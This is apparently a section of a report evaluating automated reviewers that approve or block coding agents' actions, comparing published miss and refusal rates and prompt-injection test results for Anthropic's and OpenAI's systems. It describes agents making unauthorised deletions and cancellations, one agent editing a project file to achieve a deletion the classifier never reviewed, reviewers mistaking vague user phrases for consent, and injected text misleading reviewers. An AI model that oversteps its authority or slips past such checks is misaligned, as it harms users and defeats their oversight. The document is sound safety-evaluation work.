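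Both products would probably allow the download, because Anthropic's classifier permits read-only web requests by default and OpenAI's policy targets leaked secrets, searches for credentials, weakened security and destructive actions. Both should refuse a later upload of the user's private files. In this case, a reviewer mainly limits what an attacker can do with a request and does little to detect that the stated need is false.

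### Error rates

A reviewer can miss a risky action or refuse a safe one. The published figures for both kinds of error vary enormously.

| Test | Cases | Risky actions missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | |
| Anthropic: synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | |
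| Ji and colleagues: all actions in auto mode | 142 risky, 111 safe | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues: only actions the classifier reviewed | 91 risky, 69 safe | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI: employees' requests to leave the sandbox | Not given | | 0.9% |
| OpenAI: synthetic overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% | |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injection, three kinds of harm | Not given | 0.7% | |
| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injection, all kinds of harm | Not given | 9.8% | |

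OpenAI's figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026). They measured the reviewer against requests that users had approved, so some of the 0.9% may have deserved refusal.

The only independent results in the table come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode on 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests named the exact target, while others were as vague as a stale job that "could use attention". Each simulated environment contained both items the user had authorised the agent to change and similar ones that were off limits. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe changes and blocked 22 of the 111 safe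 ones.

Of the 253 changes, 93 were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored files, it edited the project file that listed them. Anthropic exempts such edits because users can review and undo them through version control. Ji and colleagues counted these edits as real deletions because their simulation kept its state in those files, but on many real systems editing a local list would delete nothing. The 160 actions the classifier reviewed are a fairer test of it, and it missed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones.

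Another model, Claude Opus, labelled actions as safe or unsafe. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result. Auto mode made little difference over whole tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different work. Anthropic's 52 actions were mistakes that people had noticed, from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Ji and colleagues chose situations where the user's authority was hard to determine. Anthropic's sample is also small, so the 95% interval around its 17% is wide, from about 9% to 30%, but still far below 70%.

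The choice of inputs probably explains part of the gap. The classifier can't tell which of two similar jobs belongs to the user without the tool output, which Anthropic removes. It did better with commands that affected many items at once, which look risky regardless of who owns the items. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own tests, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A phrase like "Get this project running" could cause this mistake.

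All these figures are also somewhat old. Anthropic later strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. OpenAI measured its reviewer when it ran on GPT-5.4, which Vaughan reports has since been replaced by a dedicated model. Vaughan's *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) describes a Codex update on 5 August that also changed the review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities.

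### Tests with injected text

Ji and colleagues deliberately left out prompt injection. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions don't cover it either, because the agent was trying to help the user.

OpenAI's synthetic injection cases most resemble the attack in the reporting case, because OpenAI's reviewer handles only requests to cross a boundary. The reviewer caught 99.3% of cases involving hostile code, stolen secrets or uploads to outside servers. It caught 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included cases of deleting or tampering with data, though they considered most of the missed cases too minor to block. They also report that people and automated attackers misled the reviewer in other tests.

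Anthropic commissioned a broader test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off, so the reviewer had almost no attacks left to block.

In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with auto-review and 19.03% with full access. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the difference can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result, which seems reasonable because Anthropic paid for the test and it compares Anthropic's product with a competitor's.

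Success in that test meant serious harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the published figures here measures how often a reviewer approves a plausible request for access that the task doesn't need. The 58 sufficiently wide requests that Yang and colleagues obtained from hostile projects would make a good test set, together with requests from honest projects with similar obstacles.

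### Fewer questions for the user

The best argument for automated review is that people review requests badly. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. Its performance stayed level through long sessions.

The same experiment gives some evidence that the commands auto mode misses are also harder for people to catch. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Asking a person to check auto mode's approvals would therefore have added very little.

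Automated review also interrupts people far less often. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three.

Using a second model as the reviewer should reduce the demand for lasting rules. For the attack in the reporting case, this matters more than the time saved. People often accept a broad rule to stop the questions, whereas a reviewer model can answer the same question repeatedly without storing a rule. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such rules still let commands bypass Codex's reviewer, which is why OpenAI warns against them.

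A reviewer could also direct the user's attention to the most suspicious requests. Suppose again that 1 request in 1,000 is hostile, and that the reviewer refuses 83% of hostile requests and 0.4% of honest ones, as in Anthropic's first two tests. Out of a million requests, it would refuse 830 hostile and 3,996 honest ones. If the harness passed only the refused requests to the user, about 17% of what the user saw would be hostile instead of 0.1%. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer can tell the two kinds apart, and it would rarely refuse a hostile request that looks exactly like an honest one.

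### When the reviewer refuses

Users can see only part of how these decisions are made. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy and lets users replace it, and Codex keeps transcripts of the reviews. Claude Code can print its rules, but its notices often give only a rule's name, and *Ajar* notes that Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code. This supports Michael and Roesner's complaint that users can barely see or control automatic review.

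Anthropic says that when the classifier blocks an action, Claude sometimes asks the user directly for permission. This question is less reliable than an approval dialog because the model writes it in the ordinary conversation, without the command and fixed answers that the harness would supply. If the user agrees, the classifier may count the reply as authorisation.

Anthropic limits what a user's message can approve by requiring it to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. Writing "you can force-push" without naming the branch doesn't approve the push, and no message can override a hard deny rule. Codex's method is safer because the user picks the exact action from a list of recent denials.

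One clear advantage of refusing a request over asking the user first is that the agent has to look for another way. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it receives. In the reporting case, the obvious alternative, running the project without the sample data, works. The reviewer would not have to determine whether the note was true, but it would have to refuse an ordinary download, and it approves about 99% of what it reviews.
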